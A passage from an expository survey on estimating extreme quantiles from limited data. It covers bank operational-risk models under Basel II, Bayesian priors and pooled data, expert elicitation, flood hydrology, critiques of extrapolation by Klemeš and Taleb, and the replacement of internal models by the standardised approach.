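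Other methods enlarge the sample. *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* (2021) combines estimates of γ from several samples, such as the records of different banks, and uses the result in each sample's Weissman formula. Since most of the error in a long extrapolation comes from γ, pooling can help a great deal if the samples share one tail index. *Extreme quantile regression in a proportional tail framework* (2020) likewise estimates a single γ for all circumstances and lets only the frequency of extreme values vary. *Weighted and Truncated Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring* (2026) adapts the formula to incomplete records, which would include lawsuits whose final cost is still unknown. Its main theorem again requires ln(k/(np)), adjusted for the censoring, to be small compared with √k.

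In *Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects*, Li and Castro-Camilo (2026) estimate how much a cause changes an extreme quantile. They use the data directly for the body of the distribution and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the tail. They apply this method to the effect of human-caused warming on extreme rainfall in the Austrian Alps.

All of these methods require some assumption about the tail, as Engelke and colleagues acknowledge even though they recommend extreme value theory. In conformal prediction, for example, fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest past prediction errors replaces the infinite intervals with finite ones. But the guarantee, which originally held for every sample size and distribution, then holds only in the limit of large samples and under conditions on the tail.

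## Fitting a whole distribution and adding outside information

A bank that extrapolates from the largest thousand of its 10,000 losses does not use the other nine thousand. If it knew that all its losses followed a lognormal distribution, the small ones would also help estimate the tail, because two parameters, μ and σ, determine the entire curve. For operational risk, Shevchenko and Peters favour choosing a family of distributions for all the losses and estimating its parameters from every record. Where records are scarce, the bank adds knowledge from other banks and from its own staff.

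### What knowing the family is worth

A fitted lognormal puts the 0.999 quantile at e^(μ + zσ), where μ and σ are now estimates and z = 3.09. With n losses, the estimate of μ has a variance of σ²/n and the estimate of σ has a variance of about σ²/(2n). The two errors are independent, so the logarithm of the estimated quantile has a variance of σ²/n + z²σ²/(2n). As with Weissman's formula, the relative standard deviation of the quantile is approximately the square root of this:

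σ√((1 + z²/2)/n)

For σ = 2, reaching an error of 10 percent takes about 9,240 observations, compared with 140,986 for the empirical quantile. The table compares the two methods at other levels.

| Exceedance probability p | Observations needed by counting | Observations needed by fitting | Expected exceedances in the fitted sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,513 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 4,675 | 2,900 | 290 |
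| 0.01 | 22,299 | 5,900 | 59 |
| 0.001 | 140,986 | 9,240 | 9 |
| 0.0001 | 1.02 million | 12,700 | 1 |

Counting needs 15 times as many observations as fitting at p = 0.001, and 80 times as many at p = 0.0001. But the fitted estimate depends more on the assumed distribution further into the tail. A sample of 12,700 contains only about one loss above the 0.9999 quantile, so the estimate comes almost entirely from smaller losses and the assumption that connects them to the tail.

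When we fit a lognormal to all of a bank's losses, a very small loss can raise the estimate of very large ones. Suppose a bank has a thousand losses with a median of €1 million and an estimated σ of 2, and then records a loss of €18,000. The new loss raises the estimated one-in-a-thousand loss by half a percent. It makes the distribution look more spread out, and a lognormal that spreads further to the left must also spread further to the right, although nothing about fraud or lawsuits requires this.

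If the assumption is right, recording every loss greatly reduces the years of records needed to fit a distribution, though it didn't for counting. By the single-loss approximation, a bank with ten losses a year would need about 1,270 years of records to estimate its one-in-a-thousand-year loss with a 10 percent error, while a bank with a thousand losses a year would need about 20. The 20-year figure holds only if the card frauds that make up most of the bank's records follow the same curve as its worst lawsuits.

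### The loss distribution approach

Banks and insurers call the standard version of this method the loss distribution approach. Under Basel II, a bank would divide its losses into cells, of which there were 56 if it used all eight of the Committee's business lines and all seven types of event. For each cell, it would then:

1. choose a distribution for the number of losses in a year, usually the Poisson, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate;
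2. choose a heavy-tailed distribution for the size of a loss;
3. estimate the parameters of both, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the recorded losses most probable;
4. simulate many years, drawing first a number of losses and then a size for each, and take the total that one simulated year in a thousand exceeds.

A bank that couldn't justify its assumptions about how the cells were related had to add up their quantiles. Shevchenko and Peters point out that with heavy tails the true quantile of the total can be higher than this sum, even though adding the quantiles treats the cells' worst years as coinciding.

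According to Opdyke, nearly all banks with their own models used this approach in 2017. *Modeling dependency between operational risk losses and macroeconomic variables* (2026) describes it as still widespread in internal models, even though banks can no longer use it to set regulatory capital. *Pricing the DeFi Tail* (2026) applies it to decentralised finance, where blockchain programs called protocols do some of the work of banks. The paper caps each simulated loss at the largest amount at risk in any one protocol in the sector. This cap is unusually reliable outside information, because a single event can't cost more than that.

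Opdyke separates three sources of error in the final figure. Model error comes from choosing the wrong family for the number or the size of the losses. Sampling error remains even with the right family, because a different set of losses would have produced different parameters. Only more information reduces it. Approximation error arises when the bank finds the fitted model's quantile by simulating too few years or using a shortcut formula. The figure of 9,240 observations accounts only for sampling error. Opdyke thinks model error probably causes an enormous share of the variation in these estimates, and complains that practitioners and researchers have largely ignored it.

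Larsen (2015), in *Operational Risk Models and Maximum Likelihood Estimation Error for Small Sample-Sizes*, measured the sampling error for five families of distributions. Larsen fitted each family to real losses above €100,000 from ORX, a consortium through which banks share loss data. Treating each fitted curve as the truth, Larsen then drew 40,000 samples of each size from it, refitted the same family to every sample and recalculated the 0.999 quantile of the yearly loss. The table gives the standard deviation of these estimates as a percentage of the true quantile, so ε is twice as large.

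| Family | True quantile (€ million) | 100 losses | 500 losses | 2,500 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 9.8 | 31% | 13% | 6% |
| Lognormal | 47 | 56% | 22% | 10% |
| Log-logistic | 411 | 114% | 35% | 15% |
| Pareto | 213 | 137% | 38% | 15% |
| Generalized beta | 152 | 3,437% | 168% | 47% |

The lognormal row is close to what the formula predicts. The generalized beta distribution has four parameters and includes the Weibull, the lognormal and the log-logistic as special cases. A bank might choose it to avoid picking one of them, since estimates from the five curves differ by a factor of about 40 on the same losses. But with 500 losses, the standard deviation of its estimates was larger than the quantile.

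The errors were also lopsided. With 100 lognormal losses, one estimate in twenty was at least 56 percent too low and one in twenty was at least 114 percent too high. More than half the estimates were too low, although the average estimate was 7 percent too high.

### Updating a prior

Analysts often use Bayesian statistics to add outside information. They start with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of a parameter is before they see the bank's own data. They then multiply the prior by the probability of the data under each value and rescale the result to add up to 1, which gives the posterior distribution.

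Shevchenko and Peters work through an example with the number of losses. An expert expects 0.5 losses of a certain type a year, and puts the probability that the true rate is between 0.25 and 0.75 at two-thirds. A gamma distribution, a common choice for unknown rates, can match both statements. The updated estimate after T years is then

(3.4 + number of losses)/(6.8 + T)

The expert's opinion therefore counts as much as 6.8 years of records containing 3.4 losses. After one year without losses, the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.44, and after two it falls to 0.39. An estimate from the bank's records alone would be zero in both years.

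They then simulate a bank with a true rate of 0.6 that happens to have no losses for four years. By then the updated estimate is about 0.32, roughly half the true rate. If the original prior comes from industry data and an expert at the bank estimates 0.7, their formula for combining both with the bank's losses gives about 0.50 after the same four years. The expert in this example was close to the true rate. The formula also assumes that the expert formed an opinion without looking at the bank's losses, since otherwise it would count them twice.

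For heavy-tailed losses, an error in the rate is less serious than an error in the tail index. With α = 2, halving the rate lowers the one-in-a-thousand yearly loss by only about 30 percent. Shevchenko (2008), in *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty*, gives the corresponding update for α. If the prior has the weight of a observations and a mean of a/b, the updated estimate is

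(a + n)/(b + S)

where n is the number of losses above the threshold and S is the sum of the logarithms of their ratios to it.

In the first example, extrapolating from the three largest of the ten yearly totals gave a tail index of 0.92 and an estimate of €2.3 billion for the one-in-a-thousand year. If industry data suggest an index of 2, with the weight of 20 observations, the combined index is 1.73 and the estimate falls to €126 million. With a prior of the same weight and a mean of 1, the estimate is €1.5 billion. Both figures look more reasonable than the original, but they differ by a factor of 12 because of the prior, and the bank's own three observations have little effect on either.

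### Allowing for uncertain parameters

Shevchenko describes it as common practice to calculate the 0.999 quantile as if the estimated parameters were exact. Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure Probability Under Parameter Uncertainty*, show that firms that do this fail more often than intended, even if they have chosen the right family. For exponential losses, the true probability that next year's loss exceeds the firm's capital is

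(1 + ln(1/p)/n)^(−n)

For p = 0.001 and five yearly totals, the number Basel II required, this is 1.3 percent, or 13 times the target. With ten totals it is 0.52 percent, and with a hundred it is 0.13 percent. These are averages over all the samples a firm might have drawn. They also apply to a Pareto distribution with a known minimum, because its logarithms are exponential.

The Bayesian remedy is a predictive distribution, which averages over the parameter values in the posterior. Suppose a bank knows that its losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of €1 million, but considers α = 1 and α = 3 equally likely, so that its one-in-a-thousand loss is either €1 billion or €10 million. The predictive chance of exceeding x million is 0.5/x + 0.5/x³, which equals 0.001 at about €500 million. Using the average α of 2 would give a quantile of only €31.6 million. The predictive figure is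 higher because nearly all the very large losses come from the α = 1 tail.

Gerrard and Tsanakas show that this method brings the failure rate back to its target for several families, including the lognormal, the exponential and the Pareto. With ten observations, the correction raises capital by 44 percent for exponential losses. For Pareto losses it raises an estimate of €31.6 million to about €145 million.

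Shevchenko tested the method on simulated losses drawn from a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, with an average of ten losses a year. The prior was flat, so all the information came from the losses. The table shows one simulated bank, with amounts in thousands. The true quantile was about 4.9.

| Years of data | Losses | Quantile with parameters taken as exact | Predictive quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
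| 5 | 43 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 101 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 15 | 150 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 204 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 40 | 391 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 1,015 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 400 | 4,003 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Across 100 such simulations, the gap between the two estimates after 40 years averaged about 10 percent of the true quantile. The predictive quantile can still fall below the true quantile. After five years it was less than half the true value, because this bank's early losses happened to be small. The method corrects the average failure rate across many banks, but it does little for a bank whose short history was unusually mild.

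An estimate from a fitted distribution can also be too high. Shevchenko and Temnov (2009), in *Modeling operational risk data reported above a time-varying threshold*, simulated five years of Pareto losses with α = 2, averaging 50 a year before they removed those below a reporting threshold. The predictive quantile was 1,805, more than twice the true value of 824. A higher threshold, which left fewer losses, raised it to 2,367. The estimates approached the true value as the years accumulated, but Shevchenko and Temnov warn against relying on this convergence in practice, because law, politics and the economy keep changing the parameters. They suggest setting a minimum level of uncertainty, as many insurance solvency rules do.

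The adjustment tends to be larger for quantiles further into the tail. In an insurance example in *A Unified Micro-Model for Loss Reserves, IBNR and Unearned Premium Risk* (2025), it raised the 0.6 quantile by 3.8 percent and the 0.95 quantile by 11.3 percent. The paper notes that insurers who make this adjustment may be less competitive because they have to raise their premiums. Shevchenko suggests that a prior based on expert opinion or other banks' data could make the adjustment much smaller.

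### Pooling banks and rivers

Banks can get such data from ORX, which collects its members' losses above €20,000, or from commercial databases of publicly reported losses. The simplest way to combine an industry estimate with a bank's own is to weight each in inverse proportion to its variance. If the relative standard deviation is 60 percent for the bank's estimate and 20 percent for the industry's, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and the combined estimate has a relative standard deviation of 19 percent.

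The calculation requires both estimates to be unbiased, which Shevchenko and Peters call questionable for external data. Banks differ in size, business and controls. If the industry figure is 50 percent too high for this bank, the combined estimate will be 45 percent too high on average, and the stated 19 percent does not include that bias.

A better method allows for differences between banks. It assumes that each bank has its own parameters, and that these vary around an industry average. The data from all the banks show how much they vary, and the resulting distribution serves as the prior for each one. For lognormal losses with a known σ, the weight on a bank's own estimate of μ is

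n/(n + σ²/σ₀²)

where σ₀ is the standard deviation of μ across banks. With σ = 2 and σ₀ = 0.5, a bank's own data get half the weight after 16 losses and 91 percent after 160. An unusual bank can therefore move away from the industry average fairly quickly.

The formula treats σ as known, but uncertainty about σ accounts for 83 percent of the variance of a fitted 0.999 quantile. Adding 0.1 to σ raises the quantile by 36 percent, while adding 0.1 to μ raises it by about 10 percent. Shevchenko and Peters acknowledge that in practice σ often comes from expert opinion alone. A full Bayesian treatment can estimate both parameters, but it needs informative data on how σ varies between banks.

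Hydrologists pool data in a similar way. To estimate extreme flows at a place with no gauge, *Statistical regionalization for estimation of extreme river discharges* (2016) uses a "region of influence", a group of gauged sites that resemble the target in terrain and weather. It estimates a complete extreme value distribution for the target, which keeps the hundred-year flood above the fifty-year flood. Some older methods can reverse that order because they estimate each return level separately. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for monthly maxima of instantaneous flow* (2016) pools several river catchments and gets more from each record by using the highest flow of every month instead of every year. Pooled rivers add less information than the same number of independent records would, because one storm can flood several rivers at once.

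Choosing what to pool means trading sample size against similarity. Larsen would generally put similarity first, even if the estimate becomes less stable. *Pricing the DeFi Tail*, however, pools protocols of very different sizes because no single protocol has had enough losses to support a fit, and it acknowledges that this is a recognised problem.

Shevchenko and Peters point out that pooled databases also tend to lack the records of companies that collapsed. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and a minimum of €1 million, and every loss above €50 million bankrupts the bank and never reaches the database. Estimating the one-in-10,000 loss by counting the recorded losses would then give €45 million instead of €100 million. A fitted Pareto curve would still give about €99 million, because only one loss in 2,500 is missing and the fit uses all the others.

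This is a good reply to the objection if the missing losses follow the same curve as the others and each failed bank is missing only its fatal loss. If a failed bank's whole record disappears, and the banks that failed had heavier tails than the survivors, the banks left in the database are safer as a group than all the banks that existed.

Sharing data can create a further problem for regulators. Gerrard and Tsanakas note that it lowers each firm's chance of failure but also leads firms to make the same mistakes. If the shared sample happens to contain unusually few large losses, they will all hold too little capital at the same time.

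### Asking experts

In the scenarios that Basel II required, managers and risk specialists describe losses that the bank might suffer. Many of them know little about probability, so the wording of the questions matters. Shevchenko and Peters report that operational risk staff understand questions about how often to expect a loss of a given size. If the answer is "a loss of L or more every d years", and the bank has λ losses a year, then

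λ × P(loss > L) = 1/d

Suppose a bank has ten losses a year with a median of €100,000, and an expert expects a loss of at least €50 million every 40 years. Each loss then has a 1 in 400 chance of being that large. A lognormal distribution satisfies both conditions if σ is about 2.2, which puts the one-in-a-thousand year at roughly €377 million by the single-loss approximation. If the expert had said 20 years instead, the figure would be about €789 million, and few people could say with confidence which interval is right.

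Another method treats the expert's opinion as a number of imaginary observations, so it doesn't need a family of distributions. In an example from Shevchenko and Peters, an expert gives a loss a 10 percent chance of exceeding $120 million. If that opinion counts as ten observations, one of them is above $120 million. The bank then records eight losses, three of them above that level, so the combined estimate of the chance is 4 in 18, or 22 percent.

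The largest recorded loss is $280 million, so beyond that point the estimate relies only on the expert's figures. If we draw straight lines between the expert's points, the combined one-in-a-thousand loss is about $591 million, just below the stated maximum. Shevchenko and Peters cite a suggestion that opinions about such rare events often deserve the weight of fewer than ten observations, and possibly only one. But even a weight of one would lower the one-in-a-thousand loss only to about $557 million, because there are no data in that range to replace the expert's opinion.

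The estimate can therefore depend heavily on people who may be poor judges of rare events and who seldom get to learn from their mistakes. One response is to test them first. Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok (2024), in *Using the classical model for structured expert judgment to estimate extremes*, asked seven experts to estimate the ten-year and thousand-year flood flows on the tributaries of the Meuse, giving a range and a central value for each. The researchers asked for flows because people who work with rivers have a feel for them, but not for the shape parameter of a distribution.

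The researchers knew the ten-year flows from measurements, which they withheld from the experts. They checked how often the true values fell within each part of an expert's range. About one in twenty should fall below the range and one in twenty above it. The researchers gave most of the weight to the two most accurate experts when they combined the estimates of the thousand-year flows with the river records.

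Used alone, the records were informative only about the more frequent floods, and the experts' estimates reduced the uncertainty only for extreme ones. Rongen and colleagues judged the combination the most plausible. They also cite a study of earlier expert panels, which found that weighting experts by their test performance gave more accurate results than weighting them randomly.

The method assumes that experts who judge ten-year floods well will also judge thousand-year floods well. Rongen and colleagues could test the experts only on ten-year floods, because the records are too short to check estimates of thousand-year floods.

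## The case against relying on extrapolated quantiles

Nobody can check a fitted curve's estimate of the thousand-year flood against a short record, so some hydrologists, statisticians and bank risk managers conclude that we shouldn't rely on such estimates. They mostly accept the mathematics of extrapolation but doubt that its assumptions hold where there are no data.

### Statistics without hydrology

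The hydrologist Vít Klemeš argued for decades that more refined mathematics had added nothing to what we know about extreme floods. In *Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions. I* (2000), he compared modern flood statistics with the methods of fifty years earlier, when engineers extended a curve of recorded flows by eye. He considered the modern distributions "no more, and quite likely less, valid" for rare events than the older methods (quoted in Koutsoyiannis, 2003, *On the Appropriateness of the Gumbel Distribution in Modelling Extreme Rainfall*).

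An earlier essay, Klemeš's *Statistics and Probability* (1994), describes how a leading American specialist asked for flood data to test a new regional model, wanting only the numbers and no information about the rivers. As a prank, Klemeš made the numbers up. The specialist noticed that some of the model's parameters suggested a small uniform region and others a large varied one. Klemeš replied that both were right, because the small region was his desk and the large one his imagination. The model had put the region's ten-thousand-year flood at 2.5181, in unknown units, with parameters to eight decimal places.

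The prank shows that the method made no use of hydrology, which is a serious weakness if a river behaves differently in very large floods. It doesn't show that real flood records are uninformative, because any formula, even a simple average, produces a number from invented data.

Klemeš illustrates this with a river whose basin includes a lake that rarely overflows. The lake holds back part of the water, so the floods in a 30- or 40-year record come from the rest of the basin. A curve fitted to that record might make a flow of 400 cubic metres per second a ten-thousand-year flood. With the lake full, it might be only a hundred-year flood. If very high water could also escape over a mountain pass into the next valley, the same flow might be a million-year flood. These figures are invented, but such lakes exist. Lake Elsinore controls about a third of the Santa Ana basin in California and had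 added to floods downstream only a couple of times in some 80 years. Fitting the ordinary floods better would not show what happens when such a lake fills.

Klemeš describes a Canadian power company that tested the safety of its dams using a thousand-year snowpack extrapolated from 20 to 50 years of records. In northern Canada, snow that deep might not melt in one summer. It would then build up from year to year, and a distribution fitted to separate winters would no longer apply.

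Extreme value theory doesn't remove this difficulty. Klemeš quotes the statistician P. A. P. Moran, who pointed out in 1959 that the limiting distribution depends on the tail, which usually lies outside the observations and "can only be guessed at". Convergence to the limit can also be slow. Koutsoyiannis calculated the exact distribution of the largest of a million normal values and found that it still differed visibly from the limiting form. A river or rain gauge records far fewer events, perhaps 10 to 100 floods or storms a year. In response, Koutsoyiannis recommends a heavier-tailed extreme value distribution, but using it still requires extrapolation.

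Klemeš also calls these estimates practically unfalsifiable, and suggests that even a reservoir that ran dry in each of its first five years wouldn't disprove an estimated chance of 3 percent. That example goes too far, because if the estimate were right and the years were independent, the probability of five dry years in a row would be about 1 in 41 million. The criticism is fairer when there are no exceedances, which is the usual outcome. Fifty years without one have a probability of 95 percent if the yearly chance is 0.001, and 61 percent if it is 0.01, so they hardly help us choose between the two.

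### Taleb's kappa

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, argues that a sample from a fat-tailed distribution gives too little information about that distribution. Textbook results often describe what happens as the sample grows without limit, and real samples may be too small for those results to apply. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) proposes kappa (κ) as a measure of this problem.

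Let M(n) be the average distance between the sum of n observations and its expected value. Kappa describes how fast this distance grows:

M(n) = M(1) × n^(1/(2 − κ))

For a normal distribution κ is 0, so M(n) grows like √n and the typical error of the average, M(n)/n, shrinks like 1/√n. If κ were 1, M(n) would grow as fast as n, and averaging more observations would not reduce the error.

For a Pareto distribution with α = 3, Taleb gives a κ of about 0.32 for samples of 30. Averaging 30 observations reduces the typical error by a factor of 3.9, compared with 5.5 for the normal, so 30 Pareto observations reduce the error as much as about 16 normal ones. With α = 1.5, 100 Pareto observations reduce it as much as about 12 normal ones.

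Taleb also states that it takes 543 observations from the Pareto with α = 3 to match 30 from a normal distribution. That figure comes from a shortcut formula that doesn't follow from the definition of κ. Taleb's own values of κ imply about 60.

Kappa concerns averages. One enormous loss can double an average, but it moves an empirical quantile by at most one rank. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite and κ is undefined, yet the median is still easy to estimate. The Hill estimator is an average, but the logarithms it averages have a fairly low κ if the power law is exact, so it avoids most of the problem. Taleb's argument therefore casts more doubt on estimates of the average loss than on extrapolated quantiles, for which the greater danger is that the power law is wrong.

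### Bankers against the 99.9 percent standard

Some of the strongest criticism of the Basel II standard came from people who had to apply it. In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, Cope, Mignola and colleagues (2009) examined whether banks could measure a 99.9th percentile from the available internal and external loss data, as well as the difficulties of building and validating loss models. They considered many of these problems "insurmountable" and proposed changes to the rule that would avoid them.

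Mignola also chaired the loss-data consortium ORX and ran operational risk at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and few people had access to more loss data. Central Banking's *Basel's '99.9% standard' for op risk is unreliable, says ORX chief* reports that he told a conference the thousand-year standard was fundamentally flawed and misleading.

Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, argued that the choice of the 99.9th percentile had practically guaranteed unstable results that no one could compare between banks. They still wanted banks to use models, and suggested a more attainable standard, industry benchmarks, a narrower range of permitted methods, and models of what causes losses.

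A standard that banks could meet without extrapolating would have to be far lower. They would need 29 yearly totals to set an upper bound with 95 percent confidence on even the one-in-ten-year loss, and ten totals are enough only for roughly a one-in-four-year loss. A more attainable standard would therefore probably still require some extrapolation, but not nearly as far beyond the data.

### Why waiting for more data may not help

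A bank or a flood agency could wait for a longer record, but by then its oldest observations may no longer reflect current conditions.

Suppose a bank has ten losses a year from a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, and the typical loss grows by 1 percent a year without the bank noticing. The bank fits a lognormal to all its records and uses the single-loss approximation to estimate the one-in-a-thousand annual loss. The table compares the sampling error ε with the typical shortfall in the estimate from including older, smaller losses.

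| Years of records | Sampling error ε | Shortfall from old losses |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 71% | 11% |
| 50 | 50% | 21% |
| 100 | 36% | 34% |
| 200 | 25% | 50% |

The typical total error is smallest after about 45 years. Beyond that, additional data make the estimate worse.

If the growth is steady, the bank can estimate and correct for it, which raises the sampling error by only about a sixth. A new kind of lawsuit or a new dam is harder to correct for, because it may change the tail while barely changing ordinary observations.

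Variation between periods can also make a tail heavier than it appears in any one period. Koutsoyiannis considers rainfall whose distribution has a light tail within each period but a scale that shifts from one period to the next. In the simplest version, storms within a period follow an exponential distribution, and the reciprocal of their average size varies between periods according to a gamma distribution. Taken over all periods, the storms then follow a Pareto distribution shifted to start at 0. If its tail index is 5, the median storm is only 7 percent larger than it would be with the reciprocal fixed at its average value, but the one-in-a-thousand storm is more than twice as large. A record from a single period would look exponential, so analysing it would not reveal the heavier tail.

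Extremes also tend to cluster, so a series of observations contains less information about them than the same number of independent observations would. Statisticians measure this clustering with the extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1. In a series whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, the largest of n observations behaves roughly like the largest of nθ independent ones, and clusters of very high values have an average size of 1/θ.

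For example, suppose each storm affects a river for two days, and each day's level depends on the larger of that day's storm and the previous day's. Every extreme storm then produces two extreme days, so θ is 0.5. This clustering doesn't change the true one-in-a-thousand quantile q of the daily level, but a 95 percent upper bound on q now requires 5,988 daily readings instead of 2,995.

Hydrologists avoid most clusters of this kind by keeping only the highest flow of each year, but that doesn't help with slower fluctuations. According to Koutsoyiannis, long geophysical records show random changes that last for decades or centuries. Eighty yearly peaks from an unusually dry period would then give a misleading picture of future floods.

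### The chance that the model is wrong

An error bar from a fitted model assumes that the model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a way to include the chance that it isn't. They were concerned with global catastrophes, such as the feared side effects of particle accelerators, but their formula applies to any risk. If X is the event and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

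P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model gives a 0.001 chance that losses exceed a bank's capital. The model has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and in that case the true chance is 0.02. The overall probability is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00195

This is almost twice the model's figure, and slightly more than half of it comes from the case in which the model is wrong. More data of the same kind would make the 0.001 more precise but might not reduce the part that comes from the model being wrong.

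One objection is that a wrong model could just as well overstate the risk. Ord and colleagues answer that when an estimate is very low, nearly every alternative is higher. Here, the overall probability would fall only to 0.00095 if the true chance under a wrong model were zero, but would rise to about 0.05 if that chance were 1.

The correction depends heavily on its inputs. In the main example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The example assumes a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Under the same two assumptions, an estimate of one in a thousand would not change. At the level that banks and flood planners use, the correction matters only if the model is fairly likely to be wrong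 and the risk would then be much higher.

Assuming a 5 percent chance of error in the argument behind an estimate doesn't seem excessive. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. For a flood estimate, the theory might be that each year's peak is an independent draw from one distribution, and the model might be a particular extreme value curve. If the theory has a 99 percent chance of being adequate, the model a 97 percent chance given the theory, and the calculations a 99 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all three hold is 95 percent. For errors in calculation, they cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding or copying.

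The 0.02 is harder to justify, because we have to estimate the risk without a trusted model. Ord and colleagues accept that such terms usually can't be estimated accurately, but argue that even rough values can change how we read a calculation. They also recommend seeking independent arguments, which are less likely to all be wrong. If two independent estimates each have a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 0.25 percent. Two curves fitted to the same forty years of floods are not independent, but a study of what happens when the lake fills might be independent of them.

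### The end of Basel's internal models

In March 2016 the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* proposed to abolish banks' own operational risk models. The Committee said the models were complex and that banks built them so differently that no one could compare the results. It said this had eroded confidence in banks' capital ratios. The critics of the 99.9 percent standard agreed with much of this assessment but opposed abolishing the models.

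The proposed formula had two inputs. B was a charge for the size of the business, calculated from income and other accounting figures at rates that rose from 11 to 29 percent. L was based on average yearly losses over ten years, with extra weight on losses above €10 million and again on those above €100 million. For all but the smallest banks, capital in millions of euros was

110 + (B − 110) × ln(e − 1 + L/B)

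A bank with B = 260 and L = 260 would hold €260 million in capital. If L doubled, its capital would rise by only 18 percent, to €307 million.

Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues tested the formula on simulated banks whose size and risk never changed (*Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, 2016). A bank's required capital could more than double from one year to the next because one huge loss raised the ten-year average. Two banks with identical risks could therefore face very different requirements.

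Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope also found the opposite problem, that banks with very different risks could be required to hold the same capital. In one comparison, two banks of equal size and equal L each had to hold €1.185 billion. The first had relatively light-tailed losses and a true 0.999 quantile of €207 million, so its losses would exceed its capital about once in two million years. The second had a true quantile of €3.8 billion, and its losses would exceed its capital about once in 200 years. Mignola and colleagues caution that many of their riskiest combinations may not match any real bank. They also complain that a bank that fixed a dangerous weakness would see little reduction in its required capital for years.

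Both groups favoured internal models, which banks had expected to lower their capital, so they were not neutral. Their examples are still useful because anyone can check them against the formula.

The Committee simplified the formula before publishing the final version in December 2017. The rates now run from 12 to 18 percent, L is 15 times average yearly losses, and national authorities may leave losses out. The European Union has left them out in the rules it has applied since January 2025. This stops a single huge loss from sharply raising the capital requirement, but it makes the requirement even less sensitive to a bank's risk. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority set January 2027 as the start date for its version.

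The United States has taken longer. In *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC proposed in March 2026 to remove internal models for credit and operational risk. The new approach would be compulsory for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). A 2023 proposal had set the threshold at $100 billion, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). The 2026 proposal contained no deadline, and in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) expected this to make it harder for banks' risk teams to get resources to prepare. On 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that the central bank should finalise the rules that month, as Schroeder (2026) reported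 in *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*.

### Deciding without a trusted number

Regulators still had to estimate the tail when they replaced the models with a formula. Peters and colleagues trace the 2016 formula to a 2014 proposal, for which the Committee fitted four families of distributions to many banks' losses. It used the single-loss approximation to estimate each bank's 0.999 quantile, a kind of extrapolation that critics had called infeasible, and then looked for accounting figures that predicted these estimates.

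Choosing a dike's height also implies a judgement about the tail, even if the builders never state one. Suppose raising a dike by a metre would cost €10 million a year, and a flood would cause €5 billion of damage. If a government that weighs costs against expected damage decides not to build the extra metre, it is acting as if the metre would reduce the yearly chance of a flood by less than 0.002. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* disaster, argues more generally that we have to work with rough and disputed probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options.

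Klemeš accepts part of this. He cites a textbook in which the hydrologist Kite admits that "we do not know" the probability of the largest flood in a ten-year record, but adds that for practical reasons someone must assign one. Klemeš allows that an untestable assumption may be useful or even inevitable in a decision, but objects when hydrologists present it as science. A poor description of the tail can also be good enough for making a decision. Klemeš quotes a 1975 study of flood design by Slack, Wallis and Matalas, who found that assuming a normal distribution generally led to better decisions than assuming any of three more elaborate distributions.

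A sceptic can also try to make the decision depend less on the tail, first by limiting exposure. In the earlier Pareto example, lowering α from 3 to 1 raised the one-in-a-thousand loss from €10 million to €1 billion. If insurance covers the part of any loss above €50 million, the bank's share rises only to €50 million. The insurer then bears the tail risk, although it can cap what it pays. Similarly, a town can keep houses off a floodplain.

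A safety margin helps less when the tail is heavier. Doubling a bank's capital makes a loss that exceeds it one-eighth as likely if the tail index α is 3, but still half as likely if α is 1. It's therefore hard to choose the size of the margin without some estimate of α.

Engineers and authorities can also plan for the protection to fail. Engineers can build a dike that doesn't breach when water flows over it, and authorities can prepare evacuation routes or a plan for winding up a failed bank. If such measures cut the damage from a flood from €5 billion to €500 million, the expected yearly damage at a flood probability of 0.01 is €5 million, the same as it would be without them at a probability of 0.001. The town can then underestimate the probability by a factor of ten and still suffer no more damage on average than it had planned for.

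## Whether a sample can show which tail is right

Two models can fit all of a bank's recorded losses almost equally well and still predict different losses in the future. If data could rule out the wrong model, much of the case against extrapolation would no longer hold. The amount of data needed depends on which models the analyst is considering and how far into the tail their predictions match.

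### Two curves through the same points

In the lognormal distribution with σ = 2, one loss in ten exceeds about 13 and one in a hundred exceeds about 105. A Pareto tail with an index of 1.10 passes through the same two points but diverges from the lognormal beyond them.

| Exceedance probability | Lognormal, σ = 2 | Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 105 | 105 |
| 0.001 | 483 | 848 |
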